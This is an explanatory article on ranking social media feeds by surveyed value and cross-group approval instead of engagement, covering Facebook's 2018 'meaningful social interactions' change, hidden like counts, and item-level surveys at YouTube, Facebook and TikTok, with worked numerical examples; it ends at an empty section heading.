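# Ranking social media by surveyed value and cross-group approval instead of engagement

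## How feeds are ranked, and why behavior and stated wishes differ

A social media feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform's software picks and orders separately for each user. Most large platforms order feeds mainly by predicted engagement, which is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share, or time spent watching. Critics, including some former platform employees, argue that this rewards material people react to but do not value. Companies and researchers have therefore tried asking users which posts were worth their time, favoring posts that people on opposing political sides both approve of, returning to date order (a chronological feed), and letting users choose a ranking. Developers of AI assistants face a related choice, since they train and select their systems partly on user feedback.

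Some selection is hard to avoid because most users follow more accounts than they can keep up with. Before Instagram introduced its ranked feed, people missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections, according to Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. Several of these authors work on Instagram's policies.

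### From candidate posts to a score

Facebook's owner, Meta, has described how it orders posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The software first collects new posts from these sources, leaving out any that break the site's rules. It then passes thousands of signals about each post, its author and the user's past behavior to more than 100 prediction models. One model estimates how likely the user is to comment, another how long the user will watch a video, and another whether the user would find the post worth their time. The software combines the predictions into one score per post, sorts by that score, and spaces out posts from the same source. Finally, it adds advertisements and recommended posts from strangers.

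Engineers call the combining formula a value function. It is usually a weighted sum, and companies seldom publish the weights. Twitter published some in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that, taken at face value, these weights made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered worth 75. The company, now called X, released new code in 2026. X says that a neural network adapted from its chatbot Grok predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and that the final score is again a weighted combination.

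An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a platform uses the value function

Score = P(like) + 5·P(comment) + w·P(worth your time)

where P stands for a predicted probability. The last term is the predicted chance that this user would answer yes to an item-level survey, meaning a question about one post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Two posts compete for the top of the feed:

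| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(worth your time) | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

With no weight on the survey prediction (w = 0), A leads B by 0.20. Each unit of w adds 0.40 to A's score and 0.70 to B's, so B gains 0.30 on A per unit and overtakes it once w exceeds about 0.67. Over 1,000 views of the top position, replacing A with B reduces comments from 80 to 30 and raises likes from 100 to 150, leaving the total at 180 actions. This would be a steep loss for a team with a comment target but no change for a team that counts all actions equally.

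### What a company maximizes

The usual way to choose w is a randomized test. Engineers give the new formula to a random share of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two groups. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, says that metrics are often central to the decision to release a change, and that platforms typically build growth and business metrics before safety metrics. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement.

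A test of a week or two will miss slow effects, so companies also keep holdouts, random groups of users who stay on the old system for months or years. Holdouts matter most for measuring retention, or whether users keep coming back, which can be counted in daily active users. In 2019 Facebook ran a test called the Minimum Integrity Holdout, which removed every prediction of quality, such as whether a post was clickbait, and left a minimal feed. People then used Facebook less, as the researcher Jonathan Stray recounts in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says in the same interview that the benefit of such quality terms takes two years to appear, while the loss in current metrics appears at once. A team that must justify its work this quarter therefore has little reason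 to wait for the benefit.

The statement that a company "maximizes engagement" is therefore ambiguous. A company can maximize something at four levels:

- The company goal is what executives want over the years, such as revenue or the number of daily users.
- The holdout goal is what a team's changes, taken together, should improve relative to users who never received them.
- The launch metric is what a single change must improve, or at least not harm, in a short randomized test.
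- The weight in the formula is what the software applies to one prediction each time it scores a post.

Tom Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, writes that individual teams within a company often have targets for short-run engagement, while executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention. A heavy weight on comments may therefore mean only that the engineers expect comments to bring people back. Cunningham also reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that engagement-based ranking raises retention relative to chronological feeds, which is the most obvious reason companies use it.

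Outsiders know about these practices largely from leaks and one unusual workshop. Eighteen people, including staff from seven platforms and former staff of another, met off the record for a day to work out what the industry had learned about ranking by signals other than engagement. Stray and Iyer, who co-wrote the resulting paper, told Hendrix that the group agreed on about 20 propositions and then published only the public evidence for each: academic papers, company posts, news reports, and the internal documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021. The paper appeared in 2024, and a journal version followed in 2025. The propositions reflect the judgment of people who had seen the private experiments, but readers can check only the public evidence, much of which comes from a single company. Stray estimates that no platform has ranked by engagement alone since 2014 or 2015, though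 Iyer adds that the engagement terms still dominate.

### Why people engage with things they do not want

Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. The alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked. The two can disagree about a single post, such as what Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, calls the "car crash we can't look away from" (quoted in Social Media Today). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based feed amplified hostile political content that users said made them feel worse.

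A feed can serve its users badly even without a profit motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare and still goes wrong. The paper starts with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behavior will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

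In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals, the user moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do once there. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. That is a value judgment, though most people who have scrolled for longer than they intended will recognize it.

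Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still has a use for more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session then falls into two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net value of v − W. Once that interest ends, the user cannot leave until some item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

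Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net value would be negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

More moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value to the user. Take an invented example with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. When p = 0, the user views 10 items on average and gets a net value of 5. At p = 0.5 the user views 11 items for a value of 4, and at p = 0.8, 14 items for a value of 1. At p = 5/6 the session reaches 15 items and the value falls to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits altogether. The company can observe only session length, so it would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user abruptly left, a pattern people call going "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves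 the user with a net value of zero.

Now suppose the company keeps p at zero and instead finds material that holds the reflective self's interest longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93. The average session again grows to 15 items, but this time its net value is 7.5. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Retention is a better guide than session length, but in this model it is still a coarse one. The user at p = 0.8 has lost four-fifths of the original value but keeps coming back, because a visit is still slightly better than no visit. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them on average. Users who overestimate it would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, and the company would wrongly take their retention as a sign that they benefit.

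Maximizing engagement still comes close to maximizing users' welfare if no item is very moreish and all items are of roughly equal value. When the two goals clearly diverge, the most engaging content must either be more moreish than the best content or hold interest longer while giving less value per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. Surveys are one proposed way to tell which situation a given platform is in. If users' satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the platform probably has content that is both valuable and moreish.

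### The case for behavior

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. The first is that few users answer them, whereas every scroll leaves a record. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) calls survey feedback "extremely sparse" and describes a model that uses the answers to predict everyone else's. The survey term in a value function is therefore mostly a guess about people who never answered. Arcamona and colleagues point out that this guess is only as good as the company's judgment of which users are similar.

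Answers also depend on wording, so people respond differently to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" They may also describe the person they would like to be. Saying in a survey that one prefers documentaries takes much less time than watching one, so behavior is harder to fake, although organized groups do manage it.

Arcamona and colleagues go further and call the choice to engage a strong indication that people get "genuine value" from a post. As Instagram policy staff, they have an interest in that conclusion, but Stray, who wants platforms to rely less on engagement, partly agrees. He told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Asking people directly also doesn't reliably produce the feed that reformers hope for. Cunningham writes that platforms have tried it many times with mixed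 results, and were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about the partisan or crude material the companies wanted less of.

The scarcity of survey answers is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because software can predict answers with the same technology that predicts clicks, and its predictions improve with more answers. Flattering self-description is harder to correct, since a model trained on flattering answers will predict flattering answers. The potato-chip problem is similar, because a larger record of what people ate does not show what they wished they had eaten. More data of the same kind will not remove either bias, and only trials on real feeds can show which does more damage.

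Another approach, called bridging, still uses the plentiful data on behavior but favors items that people who usually disagree both approve of. Suppose that 20 percent of liberal viewers and 2 percent of conservative viewers like one post, while 10 percent and 9 percent like another. If the two audiences are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 11 percent to 9.5. A simple bridging rule might score each post by its lower figure, which would put the second post ahead, 9 percent to 2. Stray reports growing agreement that approval from a varied audience is a sign of quality. But bridging still has the weaknesses of whatever signal it uses, so if it counts likes, it depends on what people like in the moment.

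Any trial of such an alternative raises three questions. The first is how much the change reduced engagement, and over what period, since an early loss can turn into a later gain in retention. The second is what the change improved, and by which measure. Better survey answers about individual posts are a much smaller result than an improvement in people's well-being or in their feelings toward political opponents. The third is whether the company kept the change. A ranking can do well in a test but never launch, launch with too little weight to reorder many posts, or be dropped when executives change their goals.

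## Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change and other well-being measures

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the teams behind its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The company called the new target "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and said it would improve users' well-being. The documents Haugen took include the MSI formula, some of the test results, and years of argument among employees about whether the change had made discussion on the site angrier.

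### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's public reason for the change came from psychology. A month earlier, company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had written in *Hard Questions* that people who spend a lot of time reading posts without interacting tend to feel worse afterward, while contact with close friends tends to make people feel better. They cited a University of Michigan experiment, which McIntyre (2017) also describes in *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?*. By that evening, students who had spent 10 minutes reading Facebook felt worse than those who had used the time to post or talk to friends there. *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being* (2015) reports similar results from the laboratory and daily life, and attributes the effect to envy.

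*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal account of the documents, describes a less public reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Employees feared that users would eventually leave. The data scientists who studied the decline never established its cause, though they suspected that professional video was partly responsible.

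In a training video, an employee connected the two motives by saying that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But the motives conflict when an interaction increases activity on the site without benefiting anyone.

### What earned points

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count, according to internal notes described in Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Analysts also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what led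 them to post more.

In the first version of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, a like earned 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. Teams used the points to measure their success, and the company reorganized the feed to produce as many points as possible.

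The formula took no account of whether a comment was friendly. In this invented example, friends admire a family photo while other users argue under a post about a local dispute:

| | Family photo | Points | Local dispute | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 300 | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comments | 5 | 150 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 450 | | 1,570 |

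The dispute earns more than three times as many points as the photo. Even if the people arguing are all strangers to one another, the 0.3 multiplier leaves the dispute with 471 points, more than the photo earns at full weight. A five-word insult from a stranger earns 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends.

The benefits described in the research that Facebook cited came mainly from close friends, so the research gave no reason to think that such an argument would make anyone feel better. In Metz's article, Jenna Burrell of the research nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that the internal notes do not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

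### Effects on use, publishers and parties

Zuckerberg had warned that people would spend less time on Facebook. At the end of January he reported that time spent had fallen by about 50 million hours a day. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) puts the fall at roughly 5 percent. Facebook released the figure with its results for the last quarter of 2017, only 20 days after announcing MSI, so it cannot measure the full effect of the change.

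In more informative tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Metz cites a 2019 research note that credits MSI with gains in daily users, revenue, and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts differ on time spent, perhaps because they cover different periods or one counts only the News Feed. On either account, Facebook lost less than Zuckerberg's warning implied, and retention improved somewhat.

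The gain did not occur everywhere, and it did not last. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was combining it with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best on the new feed. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, but in November a Facebook analyst also found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The analyst then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites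 and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A party that runs attacks has a reason to blame an algorithm, so these accounts warrant some caution. But the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the point system would be expected to encourage such behavior.

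### What users reported

Facebook also ran user-level surveys, which ask about a person's overall experience, attitudes or well-being rather than a single post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the industry workshop paper, cites two results from 2018. In a survey of 100,000 people, those with the new ranking reported the same general well-being as a holdout group that had gone six months without it. In a holdout test, MSI ranking also raised the number of people at the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. If that increase is relative, and 400 of every 1,000 users gave the top rating before, 402 would give it after the change.

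These results seem to conflict with another finding in the Journal's account. Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. A holdout could miss such a decline because it compares people under two formulas at the same time. If publishers respond to the new formula by writing angrier posts, people in the holdout see those posts too. But the summer surveys may have picked up changes unrelated to ranking.

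Some of what Facebook promised happened. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of weighting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit, and the survey of 100,000 people found no gain in well-being, which was supposed to justify the change.

### Downstream MSI

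Much of the later argument inside Facebook concerned a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Suppose a rumor could appear in Ana's feed. Ana is unlikely to comment on it, but if she reshares it, her friends may argue about it and pass it on to their own friends. Downstream MSI ranks the rumor higher in Ana's feed because of what those other people may do, which isn't evidence that Ana will value it. Facebook's researchers had also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

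In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change for both topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. According to her written account of the meeting, he was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Within two years, MSI had gone from a stand-in for well-being to a launch metric that could block a safety measure.

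TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that employees set aside another proposal that month after hearing Zuckerberg's views. It would have demoted pages that built audiences by reposting material that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 19 percent of views of all posts from pages, but 64 percent of views of misinformation from pages. Some researchers had noted that demoting them might reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI). A Facebook spokesman told TIME that early results had shown no significant impact and that researchers had been free to continue. Zuckerberg approved several other proposals at the meeting.

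By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and that month it announced internally that it would cut it to zero. In 2021 it began reducing the weight of predicted comments and shares for political posts.

Facebook defended the 2018 change in a memo to employees, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The memo attributes the change to research on well-being, and notes that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook has a team to limit the damage. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook caused political division in general, but they don't rebut its own researchers' narrower conclusion that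 the formula encouraged publishers and parties to post angrier material.

### Hidden like counts

To improve well-being without changing its ranking, Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, which might make people less inclined to compare themselves with others. In an internal study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent and general well-being did not change. Instagram then made hiding the counts optional. According to Techdirt's *Instagram's Big Experiment With De-Prioritizing 'Likes' Fizzles*, the company said that hiding them had helped some people and annoyed others, who used the counts to see what was popular.

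According to a 2021 internal document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against Meta, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When the counts were hidden by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Neither number reliably measures what people want, because many users never look at their settings. But about 65 percent turned the counts back on when they were hidden by default, which suggests that most people wanted to see them.

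A legal settlement may now decide whether American teenagers see like counts. In August 2026, eight days after a trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and change its products to settle the states' claims over teenage social media addiction, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The terms, which needed court approval, include a ban on showing users under 18 the number of likes or reactions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The privacy group EPIC says the term hides the counts "by default", which would be weaker if teenagers could switch them back on.

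Instagram's own study suggests that the ban will reduce social comparison slightly and leave average well-being unchanged. But teenagers may respond more strongly than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1 percent change across all users may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of them. The settlement could produce better evidence because, according to the Illinois Attorney General, an independent auditor will spend five years evaluating how well its terms work.

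### Why well-being rarely decides a launch

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point.

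Effects of this size require very large surveys. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations if

Answers needed in each group ≈ 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 therefore requires about 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was evenly split, it could probably have detected an effect of about 0.02. Its null result is fairly strong evidence that MSI ranking did little for average well-being over those months. MSI ranking was one of the largest changes Facebook had ever made to the feed, so a routine adjustment would presumably have a smaller effect, especially in a short launch test.

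Changes in ranking generally had no statistically significant effect even on users' answers to questions about the product itself, such as whether they were satisfied with Facebook or thought it cared about them. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being. Small effects can matter when billions of people use a product, and experiments on individual users miss harm that spreads through friends or publishers.

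Narrower survey questions work better. In a survey called TRIPS, Meta has asked users whether they experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the past seven days. In 2020 Instagram compared users who had received its recent product changes with a holdout group that had not. Bullying was equally common in both groups, but the users with the changes reported less severe bullying. A team can act on a result like that, though it is weak evidence of whether people's lives are going better overall.

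### Fewer notifications, and evidence from the courts

Meta has published one clear case of a change that raised satisfaction, and it involved notifications rather than ranking. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces part of a post by the company's data scientists, who sent some Facebook users only the few most relevant notifications for a year. These users visited less at first, and a two-week test would have shown only that drop. Their use then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than they would have with the usual notifications. They were also more satisfied.

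Instagram's engineers avoided even an early loss by changing how they chose notifications. An earlier model used the chance that a user would click. The new one estimated how much difference each notification would make, so Instagram could stop sending those that changed little. Meta (2022) reported that the number of notifications fell substantially and engagement did not decline. Neither test measured well-being, but both show that a company can interrupt people less without losing users.

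Well-being is hard to measure, but that may not be the only reason it has counted for so little in Meta's decisions. Recently unredacted court documents indicate that the company rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Meta had also set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to declining mental health.

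## YouTube's and Facebook's surveys about individual posts and videos

Answers to general survey questions about satisfaction and well-being were too noisy to guide most of Facebook's decisions. Surveys about individual items are easier to use because each answer concerns a post or video that the ranking software can move up or down. YouTube and Facebook have both run such surveys for years and trained models to predict the answers.

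### YouTube's move from clicks to star ratings

YouTube first tried to improve on clicks by measuring how long people watched. In a 2021 post about its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match, but finds somebody talking about it in a bedroom, then clicks on another and finds much the same. A system that counts clicks treats both videos as successes. YouTube therefore added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. Retention rose in the long run, according to company statements that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

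The change also suited YouTube's plans for growth. In *YouTube Now*, Meyerson told video makers that people watched more than 4 billion hours a month on the site, but that the average household still spent several hours a day watching television.

Watch time is still a form of engagement, and an hour that someone regrets counts as much as an hour well spent. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks why if the rating is very low or high. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as what YouTube calls "valued watchtime". Suppose 100 people each watch 10 minutes of a gossip video, and 30 of them would give it at least four stars. Suppose also that 60 people each watch 10 minutes of a cooking lesson, and 48 of them would give it at least four stars. The gossip video has more watch time, 1,000 minutes to 600, but the lesson has more valued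 watchtime, 480 minutes to 300.

Ratings also help YouTube interpret other signals. If someone shares even the videos they rate one or two stars, YouTube gives that person's shares less weight. High ratings do not guarantee a recommendation, however. Some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes such videos using a model trained on the judgments of human evaluators.

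In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) at Google describe the software behind such rankings, a single neural network that predicts several kinds of response at once. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and combines them differently for each prediction. This lets it use what clicks and satisfaction have in common while still predicting each separately. The system also corrects for selection bias, which arises because people can respond only to videos they have been shown, and may click on one partly because it is at the top. Cunningham and colleagues note that the system also predicts survey answers.

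YouTube does not publish the weight it gives to these predictions. It seems to have been unsure for some time how to measure satisfaction. Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (April 2019) that the company had introduced two new internal measures of success in the previous two years but was still deciding how the new approach would work. Such measures influence how YouTube pays its staff and designs its recommendation software, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

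### How a few answers become a score for everyone

In *USM*, one of the clearest accounts of the whole procedure, TikTok engineers Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe two surveys that appear between videos in the feed. One asks whether the user liked a recent video, with the options "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if the user answers no or "only for 18+", asks why.

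A platform usually surveys a small random share of users about a random share of the items they see. This yields few answers, but they are less skewed than likes and reports, which come disproportionately from a small group of very active users. Surveys are also harder to manipulate, because an organized group cannot choose when the question appears. Meta includes videos that people skipped (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*, 2026). If only people who finished a video could rate it, the ratings would be far too favorable.

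Even a random sample becomes unrepresentative when some people ignore the question. TikTok therefore trains a second model to predict who will answer, using information such as how many surveys the user has completed before. It then gives each answer a weight of

Weight = 1/P(answers the survey | sees the survey)

so that people who seldom respond count for more when they do. Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 users:

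| | Saw the survey | Answered | Said yes | Weight per answer | Weighted yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Occasional users | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 300 |

Without weights, 135 of 250 answers are yes, or 54 percent. With weights, the figure is 900 out of 2,000, or 45 percent. The company would have gotten the same result if everyone had answered, provided that the silent users in each group felt the same as those who responded. But if annoyed users are more likely to answer than contented ones with the same habits, the weights will not correct for that difference. Large weights also magnify random error, since each occasional user who responded in the example represents 20 people. Bakhshi and colleagues limit the most extreme weights for this reason.

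Next, the company trains a model on the weighted answers to estimate the probability of each answer from information about the user, the video and its maker. For TikTok, the most useful inputs included the user's language, region and device. YouTube checks its model by comparing the predictions with answers kept out of the training data.

Finally, the predicted answers enter the value function. TikTok's formula is

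Final score = w₁·P(answer 1) + w₂·P(answer 2) + … + other scores

where the other scores include predictions of likes and follows. The weight can be negative for an answer such as "I don't like it", so that a high probability moves the video down. After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 percent. Yu and colleagues also report a gain in daily active users. These are modest improvements, and they mostly concern videos that people objected to, so they tell us little about whether the rest of the feed became more worthwhile.

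The predictions are not very accurate. One platform at the 2024 industry workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, the predictions account for only about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in people's answers.

A weak prediction can still improve a feed, because the software chooses a few items from a large number of candidates. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve,

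Expected answer = 0.2 × predicted answer

with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The top 1 percent of candidates have predictions that average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so users would rate them about 0.5 standard deviations above a random candidate. If the standard deviation is one star, that is half a star. The real gain would be smaller, because the survey prediction is only one term in the formula and overlaps with the others. The model would also be wrong about a great many individual posts. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects than for others, such as cats and politics, and might need extra survey answers where it did badly.

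Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used item-level surveys in this way, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive" across the industry. It says surveys need careful design, the answers are inconsistent, and frequent questions annoy people. Some companies use surveys mainly to judge a new ranking before launch. Pinterest, for example, asks whether its recommendations are inspiring and personally relevant.

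### Demoting tabloid-style videos on YouTube

A survey prediction will often favor items that people watch or click less, so whether a company keeps using it depends partly on how long the company will wait for a benefit. The best-known example comes from YouTube, although it involved a prediction of quality rather than a survey answer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on users' home pages in 2015 and began to rank them lower. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5 percent. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that kept the old ranking.

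YouTube's 2021 post leaves out the early loss and reports only a 0.5 percent gain in watch time over two and a half months. Both accounts could be true if watch time fell at first and then rose above its old level. But both come from Goodrow, who helped build the system, and neither includes the underlying data.

Facebook saw a similar pattern in reverse when it ranked posts without the predictions of quality for users in its Minimum Integrity Holdout. After one month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but their activity later fell below everyone else's. In both cases, a short launch test would have favored the wrong ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that most platforms do not run holdouts longer than a business quarter.

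### Facebook and "worth your time"

In early surveys, Facebook showed people two posts that could have appeared in their feeds and asked which they would rather see (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, 2015). If people often chose the post that the software had ranked lower, engineers knew that something was wrong with the ranking. The surveys showed that some viral posts, especially hoaxes, drew many comments and shares even though people would rather have seen other posts. Facebook began to demote a viral post when a significant number of people preferred other posts to it.

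Early in 2016 Facebook applied the idea to the whole feed. It asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate posts from one to five stars according to how much they had wanted to see them. Zhang and Chen, in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016), report that people had a better experience when the posts at the top were ones they would both rate highly and engage with. Facebook therefore combined predictions of ratings and engagement. It warned publishers that pages might lose traffic if people clicked on their posts more than they wanted to see them. Facebook's ranking therefore already included a survey signal when the company adopted meaningful social interactions as its goal in 2018.

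In the spring of 2019 Facebook began asking users which posts were "worth your time". Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, explain that Facebook used the answers to rank links in May and photos and videos in August. To predict whether a user would find a link worthwhile, the software considered the type of post, who had posted it, and how much engagement it had received, so engagement influenced even the survey prediction. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends, and looked for what those friends had in common, such as appearing in the same photos. In July 2020 it began using surveys to predict which posts people would not want to see.

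That year Facebook also tested ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent over 15 days. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the result suggests that people value at least some false posts less when they stop to consider them. The result is promising, but Cunningham and colleagues, who found it among the leaked documents, give no figure for the effect on engagement. Fifteen days was also too short to see how publishers would adapt, and their adaptation had been the main problem with the 2018 change.

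When surveys ask whether a post was "worth your time", people rarely choose anything but the top two answers on a five-point scale. Workshop participants said that the question does not distinguish well between posts that are somewhat worthwhile and posts that are very worthwhile. One YouTube survey addressed this problem by offering mostly positive answers: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

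Companies can also choose a survey question because it will justify the ranking they want. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until an innocuous one supports a demotion that would otherwise be controversial. Former employees say that Facebook picked its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. The answers can still be true, but a company can exercise a good deal of judgment in choosing what to ask.

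Facebook added more questions in 2021. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta announced tests in which Facebook asked people whether a post was inspirational and whether they wanted more or less about subjects such as cooking, sports or politics. The company would also examine posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. Gupta said engagement would remain one of many signals.

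Meta's current description of the Facebook feed still includes "worth your time" among its most frequently used prediction models. Meta lists these models in three groups and says those in the top group tend to be used most. The top group includes predictions that the user will click, share, interact with a post, or spend time viewing it. It also includes one prediction that is close to a stated preference: whether the user will want to see more or less from the person or page that shared the post. "Worth your time" is in the second group, along with predictions of whether the user will comment, like the post, or find a news article informative. Meta says the influence of each prediction varies from person to person. The survey has lasted more than seven years, but as a secondary signal in a system that still relies mostly on behavior.

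### The Reels interest survey

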